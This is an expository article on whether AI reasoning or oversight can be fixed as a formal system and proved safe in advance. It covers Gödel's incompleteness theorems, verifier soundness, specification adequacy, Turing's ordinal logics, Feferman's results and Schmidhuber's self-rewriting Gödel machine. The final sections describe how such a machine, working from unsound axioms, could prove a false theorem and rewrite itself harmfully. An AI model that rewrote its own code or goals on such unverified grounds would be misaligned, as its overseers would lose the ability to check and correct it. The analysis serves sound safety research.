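# Whether AI reasoning or oversight can be fixed as a complete formal system and verified in advance

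## What "fixed", "complete" and "verified in advance" mean

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or device meets a stated requirement. A correct proof covers every possible run, whereas testing covers only the runs somebody tried. Some AI safety proposals would apply this method to an entire AI system. Its designers would specify in a formal language how the system may reason or what it may do, prove that the system is safe before anyone switches it on, and rely on that proof from then on.

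Such a proposal can apply to the AI's reasoning or to its oversight. In the first case, designers fix the axioms and rules by which the AI draws conclusions, judges that a plan will work or accepts a rewrite of its own code. In the second, they fix the rules the AI must obey and an external checker that judges whether it obeys them. In both cases, "fixed" means that the language, axioms and rules stay as they were at the start. "Verified in advance" means that a proof covering everything the system will ever do exists before the system runs. This is a much stronger requirement than checking each action as it comes up.

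Results in mathematical logic, beginning with two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, bear on both kinds of proposal, but writers on AI often overstate what these results prove. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", and that verifiably safe general AI is therefore not just an engineering goal delayed by current limitations. He grants, however, that a verifier can determine whether one fixed finite system is safe at one moment. The significance of this exception depends on what "completely" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

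### Formal systems and what they prove

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* requires that an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check any proposed proof. A machine can also list all the theorems by going through every finite string of symbols in order and recording the last sentence of each string that is a proof.

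Being able to list a system's theorems is weaker than being able to decide whether a given sentence is a theorem. Every theorem eventually appears in the list, but someone waiting for a sentence that isn't a theorem never learns from the list whether it will still appear. The incompleteness theorems arise from this difference between listing and deciding.

The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. Induction contributes infinitely many axioms, one for each formula of the language, but a mechanical procedure can recognise them. PA without induction is essentially Robinson arithmetic (Q), a very weak system. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF, or ZFC with the axiom of choice) is much stronger, and mathematicians can derive all of ordinary mathematics in it.

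A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence of its language, so its theorems carry no information. A system is sound if it proves only truths. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

The contradiction-search program for a formal system T illustrates these definitions. It runs on a computer connected to a valve that must stay shut. The program lists the proofs of T one after another and opens the valve if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. It is safe exactly when T is consistent, because a consistent T has no proof of 0 = 1, while an inconsistent T proves every statement, so the program eventually finds such a proof and opens the valve.

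### Why "never" is a statement about numbers

"The program never opens the valve" can be stated exactly in arithmetic as the claim that, for every number n, the valve is still shut after step n. A computer can check this for any particular n by running the program for n steps. Logicians call a sentence a Π1 sentence, or more plainly a "never-statement", if it says that a mechanically checkable condition holds for all numbers. Many safety requirements take this form, such as that the software never sends the password or that the pump never exceeds the dose, because a number can encode a sequence of inputs as well as a count of steps. A requirement that the software eventually answers every request does not take this form, because no finite run could refute it.

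It can be very hard to prove that something never happens. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine (an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an endless tape) that looks for a counterexample and halts only if it finds one. Its 25-state table fits on a page, but nobody knows whether the machine ever halts.

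If a never-statement is false, running the program for finitely many steps reaches the step where the condition fails, and even Q can prove that it fails there. So if T contains Q and proves a false never-statement, T also proves that the condition fails at a particular step, which makes T inconsistent. Every never-statement that a consistent system containing Q proves is therefore true. Someone who doubts T's more abstract theorems can still rely on its safety proofs of this form if T is consistent, so one would like to verify T's consistency in advance as well.

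David Hilbert tried to do this for the whole of mathematics. Zach (2005) recounts in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that in 1921 Hilbert proposed to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all" in two steps: put classical mathematics into axiomatic form, then prove the axioms consistent by "finitary" means. Finitary reasoning deals with finite strings of signs and makes no appeal to completed infinite totalities. It suits consistency well because consistency is itself a never-statement, the claim that no sequence of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert told a congress in Bologna in 1928 that his collaborators had already proved number theory consistent. Two years later, at a conference in Königsberg, Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem. John von Neumann, in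 the audience, soon worked out the corollary that made Hilbert's second step look impossible, and found that Gödel already had it. Hilbert's technique removed the infinite from formal proofs, but Zach (2026) describes in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* how the consistency proof reintroduced it.

### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system is deductively complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of the first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system is deductively complete if it contains Q or can translate Q into its own terms. Given a description of such a system, a machine can construct a sentence that the system neither proves nor refutes. Adding that sentence as an axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system meets the same conditions and has an undecided sentence of its own.

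The second theorem concerns the arithmetical sentence Con(T), which is true exactly if T is consistent. A consistent system with slightly more arithmetic than Q cannot prove its own Con(T). The theorem requires the formula for "provable" inside Con(T) to behave as provability does, for instance by respecting chains of inference. With Rosser's artificial provability formula, a system does prove its own "consistency", but few logicians would accept the result as a consistency proof.

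Both proofs begin by giving every formula and every proof a code number. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" then becomes a checkable relation between numbers, and T can verify each instance of it. Write Prov(y) for "some number is the code of a proof of y". Con(T) is the negation of Prov applied to the code of 0 = 1. Gödel then showed how to construct a sentence G for which T proves

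G ↔ not-Prov(code of G).

G is true exactly if T does not prove it. Suppose T proved G. The proof would have a code number, and T could prove that this number codes a proof of G, so T would prove Prov(code of G). By the equivalence, T would also prove not-G and would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, so G is true. If a consistent T instead proved not-G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. This is not an outright contradiction, so ruling it out requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, namely that T proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such and such a checkable property". Rosser's more elaborate sentence makes this assumption unnecessary.

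The proof of the second theorem carries out the first half of this argument inside T, which gives a proof in T that Con(T) implies G. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G, which a consistent T does not do.

Programmers may prefer a version in *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a historical survey by Pascal Michel. A machine M lists the theorems of T and stops if it finds "M never stops" among them. M can refer to itself because a standard construction gives a program access to its own code. If M stopped, T would have proved a false statement that a machine never stops, which a consistent T does not do. So M runs forever, and T cannot prove that it does.

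### The valve, worked through

Let T be consistent, with enough arithmetic for both theorems to apply. The contradiction-search program for T is then safe. T can prove that the program's safety is equivalent to Con(T), because the equivalence depends only on how the program works. But T cannot prove Con(T), so it cannot prove that the program is safe. For each specific number n, T can prove that the valve is shut after n steps, but it cannot prove the general statement that the valve is shut after any number of steps.

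*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) applies this construction to ZFC and tries to make the machine small, reaching 7,910 states. The machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, which takes fewer states than searching ZFC's proofs directly, but the design relies on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. As of 21 October 2026, the record listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* was 215 states. That machine does search for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, and it comes with a computer-checkable formal proof. So even a small, simple program can be safe without the usual foundation of mathematics being able to prove it.

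Consistency alone does not rule out the opposite error, in which T proves that the valve will open when it won't. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) notes that a system settles what its own contradiction-search program does if and only if it settles its own consistency, and that showing it settles neither way requires more than plain consistency. One example is T plus the axiom "T is inconsistent". Because T does not prove Con(T), this enlarged system is consistent. But it is unsound, because it proves that the contradiction-search program for T opens the valve, which in fact stays shut forever.

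The program's safety can still be proved in another system, because Gödel's theorems always concern provability in one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are commonly misunderstood as showing that some truths cannot be proved by any means. T plus the axiom Con(T) proves the program safe in a few lines. Some systems allow a less blunt argument. In 1936, for example, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction that extends beyond the ordinary numbers and that PA cannot justify. Both proofs require accepting a principle that the original system does not supply. The new system also has its own contradiction-search program, which it cannot prove safe. Alan Turing studied the effect of adding consistency axioms without end.

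It would be a mistake to want a proof in T that T is consistent. An inconsistent T proves everything, including Con(T) and the safety of its own program, even though that program will open the valve. Under the conditions of the second incompleteness theorem, T proves Con(T) only if T is inconsistent, so such a proof would be a reason to distrust T.

If the program is changed to stop after a million steps, a finite check can settle whether it opens the valve. Anyone can disconnect the valve, run the program to the end and look, and the result can be proved in T by writing out the computation line by line. Gödel's theorems don't prevent this. The same holds in principle for any program with a bounded running time and a finite range of inputs, although there may be far too many cases for anyone to work through.

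### Theories that settle every question

The incompleteness theorems don't apply to some useful theories because they contain too little arithmetic. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is deductively complete. It is also decidable, which means an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. Alfred Tarski proved the same for the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, and for elementary Euclidean geometry.

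If polynomials describe a tank, engineers can use Tarski's result to determine whether any combination of inflow and pressure within stated limits pushes the level above a certain mark. The real numbers include the whole numbers but are easier to reason about, because no formula of Tarski's theory picks out the whole numbers. For the same reason, the theory cannot express "at every step of the program".

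Gumbau Mezquita puts this boundary between narrow AI, which he models with decidable theories of this sort, and general AI, which must be able to express arithmetic. This is a poor fit, because the contradiction-search program is very narrow, repeating a single task forever, yet T cannot prove it safe. A question falls outside these decidable theories when it involves unbounded repetition, which an ordinary loop can produce.

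### Four properties under one name

| Property | What has it | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive completeness | a formal system | the system proves or refutes every sentence of its language |
| Completeness in Gödel's theorem of 1929 | the rules of first-order logic | every sentence true in all models of some axioms has a proof from those axioms |
| Verifier completeness | a verifier | it approves every system that meets the specification |
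| Adequacy | a specification | it captures what its authors intended |

Gödel proved a completeness theorem, the main result of his dissertation, before he proved the incompleteness theorems (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). It concerns first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over individual objects and not over sets of them. A model of some axioms is any structure in which they are true. The theorem guarantees that any first-order statement true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them. This is compatible with incompleteness because PA has models besides the natural numbers. These "non-standard" models contain extra elements that come after every ordinary number. T likewise has a model in which the contradiction-search program opens the valve, at a "step" that corresponds to no ordinary number, so T cannot prove that the valve stays shut. Gumbau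 Mezquita wrongly infers from the existence of non-standard models that first-order logic is too weak to contain PA. PA is a first-order theory, but it cannot single out the natural numbers as its only model. His appeal to the incompleteness theorem still holds, since the theorem applies to PA as it stands.

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system may or must do, and either approves the system or declines to. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification. Deductive incompleteness does limit a verifier that approves programs only when T proves them safe, because it will never approve the contradiction-search program for T, even though that program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier working in a formal system like T must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates.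 False certificates are much more serious because they defeat the purpose of having a verifier, whereas designers whose safe program is declined can submit a simpler one that does the same job.

A verifier may also fail only on systems that nobody needs to check. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless settled the question for all Turing machines with five states and two symbols, which came down to 181,385,789 cases. Automatic procedures, each suited to a large family of machines, handled all but 13. The collaborators wrote individual proofs for those and verified the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

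Adequacy, meaning whether a specification matches the goal somebody authorised, is a different sort of property. Suppose the specification for the valve is "never opens". A program that does nothing meets it, and a verifier will rightly approve that program. If the valve is there to relieve pressure in a boiler, the boiler can burst even though the program passed verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that formal verification takes its specification as given, and that adequacy is a separate question that needs its own evidence. A proof cannot supply that evidence, because the goal is an intention and not a sentence in a formal language. Writing the intention down more fully helps, but the same question then arises about the fuller version. Neither stronger axioms nor a decidable theory would change this. Tarski's algorithm can establish that the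 water in a tank stays below a given mark, but someone who knows the tank still has to say where the mark should be.

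## Turing's ordinal logics: extending a formal system without end

Someone who trusts a formal system T presumably also believes that T is consistent, and can add Con(T) to it as an axiom. The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, so the natural next step is to add another axiom saying that it is consistent. Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), which came out of his doctoral research at Princeton, studies what happens when this process continues without end. His stated purpose was to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible.

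Write T(0) for the starting system, T(1) for T(0) plus Con(T(0)), T(2) for T(1) plus Con(T(1)), and so on. Each system proves the previous system's valve program safe, but not its own. Pooling the axioms of all the numbered systems gives a single system, T(ω). A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every proof in T(ω) is already a proof in some T(n). T(ω) is therefore consistent if every T(n) is. A machine can also still list its theorems, so Gödel's theorems apply to T(ω) too, and it does not prove Con(T(ω)). Adding that sentence gives T(ω+1), and the process continues.

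The starting system has to be sound, since consistency isn't enough. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system. It is easy to prove that if this system is consistent, then so is PA. Adding the system's own consistency as an axiom therefore lets us prove that PA is consistent. This contradicts the axiom already there, so the first extension is inconsistent.

### Ordinals and their notations

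Counting past all the ordinary numbers requires ordinals. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives the usual definition: a set is well-ordered if every non-empty subset has a least element, and an ordinal is the order type of a well-ordered set, meaning the pattern of its arrangement regardless of what it contains. The numbers 0, 1, 2, … in their usual order have type ω. Moving 0 to the end, after 1, 2, 3, …, gives type ω+1, because one item now comes after infinitely many others. All the even numbers followed by all the odd numbers have type ω+ω. Infinitely many copies of ω laid end to end make ω², infinitely many copies of ω² make ω³, and the first ordinal beyond all these powers is ω^ω. The integers in their usual order are not well-ordered, because the negative numbers descend forever. A well-order permits no infinite descent, so tracing any stage of Turing's process back through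 earlier stages leads to T(0) in finitely many steps.

An ordinal by itself is not enough to define a stage. Con(T(ω)) has to be a sentence of arithmetic, and to write it down somebody must supply a program that lists the axioms of T(ω). The choice of program turns out to matter a great deal. Logicians now usually describe it with a scheme called Kleene's O, which uses numbers as names for ordinals. As Welch, in *Truth and Turing*, sets it out:

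- 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for some ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next one.
- If e is a program that outputs an endless sequence of notations, each later in the construction than the one before, lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal beyond them all.

Each notation a is assigned a formal system T(a). T(suc(a)) is T(a) plus Con(T(a)), and T(lim(e)) combines the axioms of every T(e(n)), where e(n) is the program's output for the number n. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an ordinal logic as any uniform mechanical way of assigning a formal system to each notation.

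Every finite number has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because different programs can output different increasing sequences, such as 0, 1, 2, … and 0, 2, 4, …, that have ω as their limit. The ordinals that have notations are the computable ordinals. The smallest ordinal without a notation is the Church–Kleene ordinal, which is far larger than ω^ω.

The expression lim(e) is a valid notation only if e goes on forever producing valid notations in increasing order, and no algorithm can determine this for every e. Even an oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions no machine can) for all the truths of arithmetic would not be enough to decide it, because the set of valid notations is more complicated than the set of arithmetical truths.

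### Every true never-statement by stage ω+1

Turing proved that for every true never-statement there is a notation a for the ordinal ω+1 such that T(a) proves the statement. A simple program computes a from the statement. This seems to get around the first incompleteness theorem completely, at least for safety claims of the form "this never happens". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short modern proof.

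Let θ be the statement "for every number x, ψ(x)", where a machine can check ψ for any particular number. Define a program e that, given n, checks ψ(0), ψ(1), …, ψ(n). If all of them hold, e outputs the ordinary notation for n. If any fails, e outputs suc(lim(e)). Like the machine M described earlier, e refers to its own code.

Suppose first that θ is true. Then no check ever fails, so e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, … and lim(e) is a valid notation for ω, so suc(lim(e)) is a valid notation for ω+1.

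Suppose that θ is false, and that ψ fails for the number m. From m onwards e outputs suc(lim(e)), so the axioms of T(lim(e)) include those of T(suc(lim(e))), among them Con(T(lim(e))). T(lim(e)) would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

So if θ is false, T(lim(e)) is inconsistent. Equivalently, if T(lim(e)) is consistent, then θ is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, so T(suc(lim(e))) proves the implication too. T(suc(lim(e))) also has the consistency of T(lim(e)) as an axiom, so it proves θ.

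Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is a never-statement. Anyone can write out the corresponding e, and the system T(suc(lim(e))) proves the conjecture whether or not it is true. If some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, then suc(lim(e)) is not a valid notation and the system is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including the conjecture. To learn something from the proof, one has to know that the notation is valid, and it is valid exactly if the conjecture is true.

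This proof does not use the infinitely many consistency axioms added before stage ω. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a construction that needs no limit stage. Applied to Goldbach's conjecture, the construction describes a system by the rule "its axioms are those of PA, and also 0 = 1 if the conjecture has a counterexample". A machine can list these axioms by printing those of PA while it searches for a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the system has exactly the axioms of PA. But the sentence "the system so described is consistent" immediately implies Goldbach's conjecture, while the usual Con(PA) does not obviously imply it. A consistency sentence therefore depends on how the system is described as well as on which axioms it has. Turing's theorem needs stage ω+1 only because each finite stage has just one notation, so an unusual description is not possible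 before ω.

Turing recognized this, writing that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value". He explained that although his logic could prove Fermat's last theorem (then open) if it was true, accepting the notation would mean assuming the theorem. He had expected to use large ordinals with simple descriptions, but the proof used small ordinals with very artificial descriptions.

Turing had also hoped to rank theorems by depth, counting a theorem as deeper if it needed a larger ordinal. This works only if all notations for the same ordinal give systems with the same theorems, a property he called invariance. His completeness theorem rules out invariance. If all notations for ω+1 gave the same theorems, each of those systems would prove every true never-statement, which no consistent formal system does. Turing proved more general versions of this result and concluded that completeness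 and invariance are incompatible for almost any reasonable way of writing ordinals.

### Feferman's theorem

Unlike a never-statement, a requirement such as "the software eventually answers every request" has the form "for every x there is a y such that …". Turing particularly wanted his logics to prove all true statements of this form. He used axioms somewhat stronger than consistency, of a kind logicians call local reflection. For each sentence φ, there is an axiom "if T proves φ, then φ". Con(T) is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1.

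Turing wanted to prove every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y", but local reflection can't do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why by comparing the progression with a system that adds every true never-statement to T(0) as an axiom, though no machine could list these axioms. Suppose this comparison system proves everything in some stage T(b), and take the next stage's reflection axiom for a sentence φ. If T(b) does not prove φ, then "T(b) does not prove φ" is a true never-statement, and the reflection axiom follows from it. If T(b) does prove φ, then so does the comparison system, and the axiom follows again. No stage therefore proves anything that the comparison system can't, and the comparison system fails to prove some true statement of the form Turing wanted.

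In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman replaced local reflection with uniform reflection, which adds, for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)". A single axiom thus covers every number. In the valve example, T can prove that it has a proof for each number of steps, but it cannot get from "every case has a proof" to "every case holds". Uniform reflection lets it take that step. For the valve, adding T's consistency as an axiom would be enough, but uniform reflection allows the step for formulas of any complexity.

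By Feferman's completeness theorem, iterating uniform reflection from PA proves every true sentence of arithmetic. For each such sentence, there is a valid notation a for some ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) such that T(a) proves it. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), his proof simulates the ω-rule, a rule of inference that derives "φ holds for every number" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... Arithmetic with the ω-rule settles every arithmetical sentence, even if a program must generate the premises, but its proofs are infinite. Feferman replaced uses of the rule with reflection along a carefully chosen notation.

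The original proof is notoriously hard. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs and lowers the bound to ω^ω. This bound is the best possible, because for any smaller ordinal, some true sentence has no proof at any notation for that ordinal. The paper also shows how the number of stages grows with the complexity of the sentence. As Turing found, stage ω+1 suffices for a never-statement, which has a single "for all". Stage ω²+1 suffices for a sentence with three alternating blocks of quantifiers ("for all … there is … for all …"), stage ω³+1 for one with five, and so on.

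Their proof also shows where the method relies on the sentence being true. They build a tree of attempts to refute a sentence φ, in which every branch is finite exactly if φ is true. They then arrange the points of the tree in a line that is a well-order exactly if φ is true. Induction along this line proves φ, and reflection iterated along the line, plus one more step, proves that the induction is legitimate. A machine can compare any two points of the line without first determining whether the line is a well-order, just as it can run Turing's program e without first determining whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

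Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result because every truth turns up before ω^ω, so the least number of stages needed to reach a sentence cannot measure how strong it is. They add that the measure does work for natural notations, and proof theorists use it this way to compare systems. But "natural" describes the notations mathematicians actually come up with, and the term has no agreed formal definition.

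### Why a machine cannot choose the path

One possible response is to choose a full-length path through O, which contains exactly one notation for every computable ordinal. Each notation builds on those before it, so the systems along the path form a single growing sequence. Feferman showed that along some paths, iterated uniform reflection proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

*Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (Feferman and Spector, 1962) showed that some other paths, though just as long, miss true never-statements, the simplest kind of truth at issue here. The argument is roughly as follows. Some paths have a definition of a form called Π¹₁, as O itself does. Suppose every true never-statement had a proof somewhere along such a path, and we chose a stage that proves each one. By a general theorem about definitions of this form, some stage b on the path would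 lie above all the chosen stages. T(b) would then prove every true never-statement, contradicting Gödel's first theorem.

Torkel Franzén, a logician who wrote a book on these progressions, discussed this failure in *Progressions of theories*, an exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. He stressed that it does not depend on how the axioms are described, whereas the completeness theorems depend on peculiar descriptions. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) adds that the complete paths cannot be defined even with a very broad class of definitions. Finding such a path would be harder than directly identifying the truths of arithmetic it was meant to establish.

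No program can list a set of valid notations whose theories T(a) together prove every true statement of arithmetic. Suppose a program lists notations, all of them valid. A second program could then print the theorems of T(a) for each a on the list. Its output amounts to the theorems of a single formal system. That system is sound because every T(a) is sound, and it is therefore incomplete. The argument doesn't depend on how the first program works, so it covers a trained neural network as well as a short list of rules.

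If the program lists an invalid notation, the resulting system can be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). T(lim(e)) then contains a system that proves T(lim(e)) consistent, and both are inconsistent. Suppose a verifier approves any program that its current system proves safe, and sometimes extends that system. After an extension based on such a notation, it would approve every program submitted, including the ones that open the valve.

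The cautious alternative is to restrict the notations in advance to a family already known to be valid. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) describes this as Turing's partial solution. He chose one notation for a large ordinal and allowed only the notations for smaller ordinals derived from it. The classification by depth then makes sense again. But as Turing noted, a single logic can prove everything provable this way, so the incompleteness returns.

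Another option is an autonomous progression, which may move to stage a only after a stage it has already reached has proved that the notation a is valid. The language of PA can't state validity directly, because validity involves arbitrary sets of numbers, so the systems need a richer language or must prove a corresponding principle of induction instead. Nobody outside the system has to approve anything after the start. In this respect, the progression resembles an AI system that strengthens its own reasoning and accepts only extensions it can justify.

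But a machine can carry out the rule. It lists the theorems of the stages reached so far, checks whether any of them certify a new notation, and adds the corresponding stage. All the theorems it ever lists are again the theorems of one formal system, so Gödel's theorems apply to a system that extends itself by a fixed rule just as they apply to a fixed system. If the process is sound, the combined system is incomplete and does not prove its own consistency. There is also a first ordinal that the process never reaches, because no earlier stage certifies a notation for it. Someone who has accepted every earlier stage may well be willing to accept a stage for that ordinal too, but the rule doesn't provide for it.

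### Ingenuity and intuition

Turing described what was left over in terms of two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, such as that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Ingenuity arranges propositions, and perhaps figures, so that the intuitive steps are hard to doubt. In a footnote he set aside the faculty he considered most important, the ability to tell interesting topics from uninteresting ones.

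A formal system reduces the need for intuition by setting rules of inference that people accept as valid once, at the start. After that, finding a proof takes only ingenuity. Turing remarks that patience can in principle replace even ingenuity, because one can list all the theorems and wait for the right one to come up. Before Gödel, some people thought that a finite number of rules could replace all the intuitive judgements in mathematics. The incompleteness theorems ended that hope, and Turing developed ordinal logics to see how much intuition one could still remove.

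In an ordinal logic the only intuitive step is to recognise that a notation is valid, and everything else is calculation. Turing wanted such a logic to show exactly where intuition is used, to strain intuition as little as possible, and to give correct results beyond reasonable doubt whenever the intuitive steps are correct. These are sensible requirements for any system in which people approve some steps and machines carry out the rest. But marking the intuitive step clearly doesn't make it easier. The proof of Goldbach's conjecture in T(suc(lim(e))) has a single, clearly marked intuitive step that is as hard as the conjecture itself.

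### The claim that humans see what machines cannot prove

If mathematicians have to supply intuition that no formal system contains, minds may not be machines. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1961 that they are not. Suppose somebody claims that a machine is equivalent to Lucas's mind. The machine's mathematical output corresponds to some formal system T, and T has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove. Lucas can see that G is true, so by his argument he isn't that machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and went further. The biographical article *Alan Turing* reports his view that the brain must perform uncomputable physical operations, because the mind can see formally unprovable truths. The article also notes widespread disagreement about whether people really see the truth of a Gödel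 sentence.

Hilary Putnam had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1960, with what is now the standard reply. Given T, a person can prove "if T is consistent, then G is true". But T proves this too, as the derivation of Gödel's second theorem shows. To assert G itself, the person has to know that T is consistent, and if T is complicated enough to match a human mathematician, there is little reason to think anyone would know this.

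Turing's theorem strengthens the reply. Adding Con(T) to T is a mechanical step that a computer can perform as easily as Lucas can, so any human advantage would have to lie in telling which systems are consistent or which notations are valid. But a person who could do that reliably in every case could settle any never-statement by computing the corresponding notation and checking whether it was valid. Goldbach's conjecture is a never-statement, and nobody has settled it since it was posed in 1742.

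Mathematicians don't always claim to see that the systems they work with are consistent. Turing built one of his ordinal logics on a system P, adapted from Gödel's, and then declined to rely on it because he did not know whether all of P's theorems about numbers were true. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction in it in 1902. Penrose replies that individual slips don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. But even an idealised mathematician who never errs would need some way of knowing that a system matching all of her own reasoning is sound, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that she has one.

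Feferman reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in the mid-1990s and corrected several errors in its logic. He agreed with Penrose that mathematicians don't find proofs by running through a list, but a formal system might still list every theorem they could ever reach. He later proposed a position between the two camps, in which people accept the principle of induction for any property they come to regard as definite, including properties nobody has named yet. A machine can apply this principle mechanically to new vocabulary, but the principle doesn't belong to any one formal language. The induction axioms of PA cover only the formulas of PA's own language, and a designer who fixes an AI system's language in advance limits its induction in the same way.

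## The Gödel machine: self-modification only after proof

A Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised the details until 2006. The machine starts with one formal system, A, and uses proofs in A to judge every change to itself.

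A Gödel machine runs two programs that share the computer's time. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite is better than not making it. A rewrite can change both programs, so the proof searcher can also replace itself.

### What the axioms describe

To prove anything about the effects of a rewrite, the machine needs a formal description of itself and its surroundings. The axioms of A describe:

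- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next
- rewards and costs, including computing time and the physical cost of actions
- the environment, or whatever is known about how inputs depend on earlier outputs
- the initial program, including the proof searcher
- the utility function, usually the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

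A also contains the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The environment axioms can be weak and might specify only that the environment follows an unknown probability distribution from a given set.

The searcher tests "proof techniques", which are short programs that output proofs. They can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they can't insert a step that doesn't follow. One instruction turns part of the machine's current memory into a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at a certain step, so the machine can use what it has observed as well as what it has deduced.

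Each proof technique gets a share of time that depends on its length. If a technique would find a proof in a certain number of steps, the searcher finds one within a constant multiple of that number. If each extra bit of length halves a technique's share, the constant for a 100-bit technique is 2^100. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find a provably faster searcher and switch to it.

### The theorem that permits a rewrite

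A program called switchprog carries out the proposed rewrite, and a single bit, the switchbit, determines whether it runs. Before the machine can set this bit to 1, it has to prove a "target theorem" about some time t₁ in the near future:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1, environment at t₁) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0, environment at t₁).

Here u is the utility function. The left side is the expected utility of running switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility of continuing with the current program. Once the machine has the proof, it checks that t₁ hasn't passed, sets the bit, waits until t₁ and transfers control to switchprog.

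If the machine carries on without making a proposed rewrite, it keeps searching for others. The target theorem therefore compares the proposed rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rests on this comparison. It states that if the formal system A is consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for a different one. The optimality is global only relative to the given utility function, axioms and searcher. If the current searcher is very slow, for example, a modest rewrite now can have higher utility than waiting for an excellent one.

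Consistency is too weak an assumption for this result, because a consistent system can prove a false target theorem. Suppose A contains PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", and the utility function rewards opening the valve. A then proves that the program that searches for a contradiction in PA will open it. The machine could rewrite itself to run that program and wait forever for the reward. If the machine's lifetime is finite and known, and the axioms specify the environment completely, comparing the two utilities can reduce to a finite calculation, which a consistent system with enough arithmetic gets right. But the hardware and environment axioms must still be true of the actual computer and world, which no proof in A can establish. Schmidhuber recognises that physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version in which theorems hold only with a certain probability.

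A rewrite could also lead to harmful rewrites later. Schmidhuber replies that the target theorem already covers these, since the utility of the first rewrite includes all its consequences. To prove the theorem, the machine may therefore have to show that a successor that acts on its own proofs will act well. This is difficult because a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

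The machine can change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. This protects the original goal even if the designers specified it inadequately.

### Improvements the machine has to ignore

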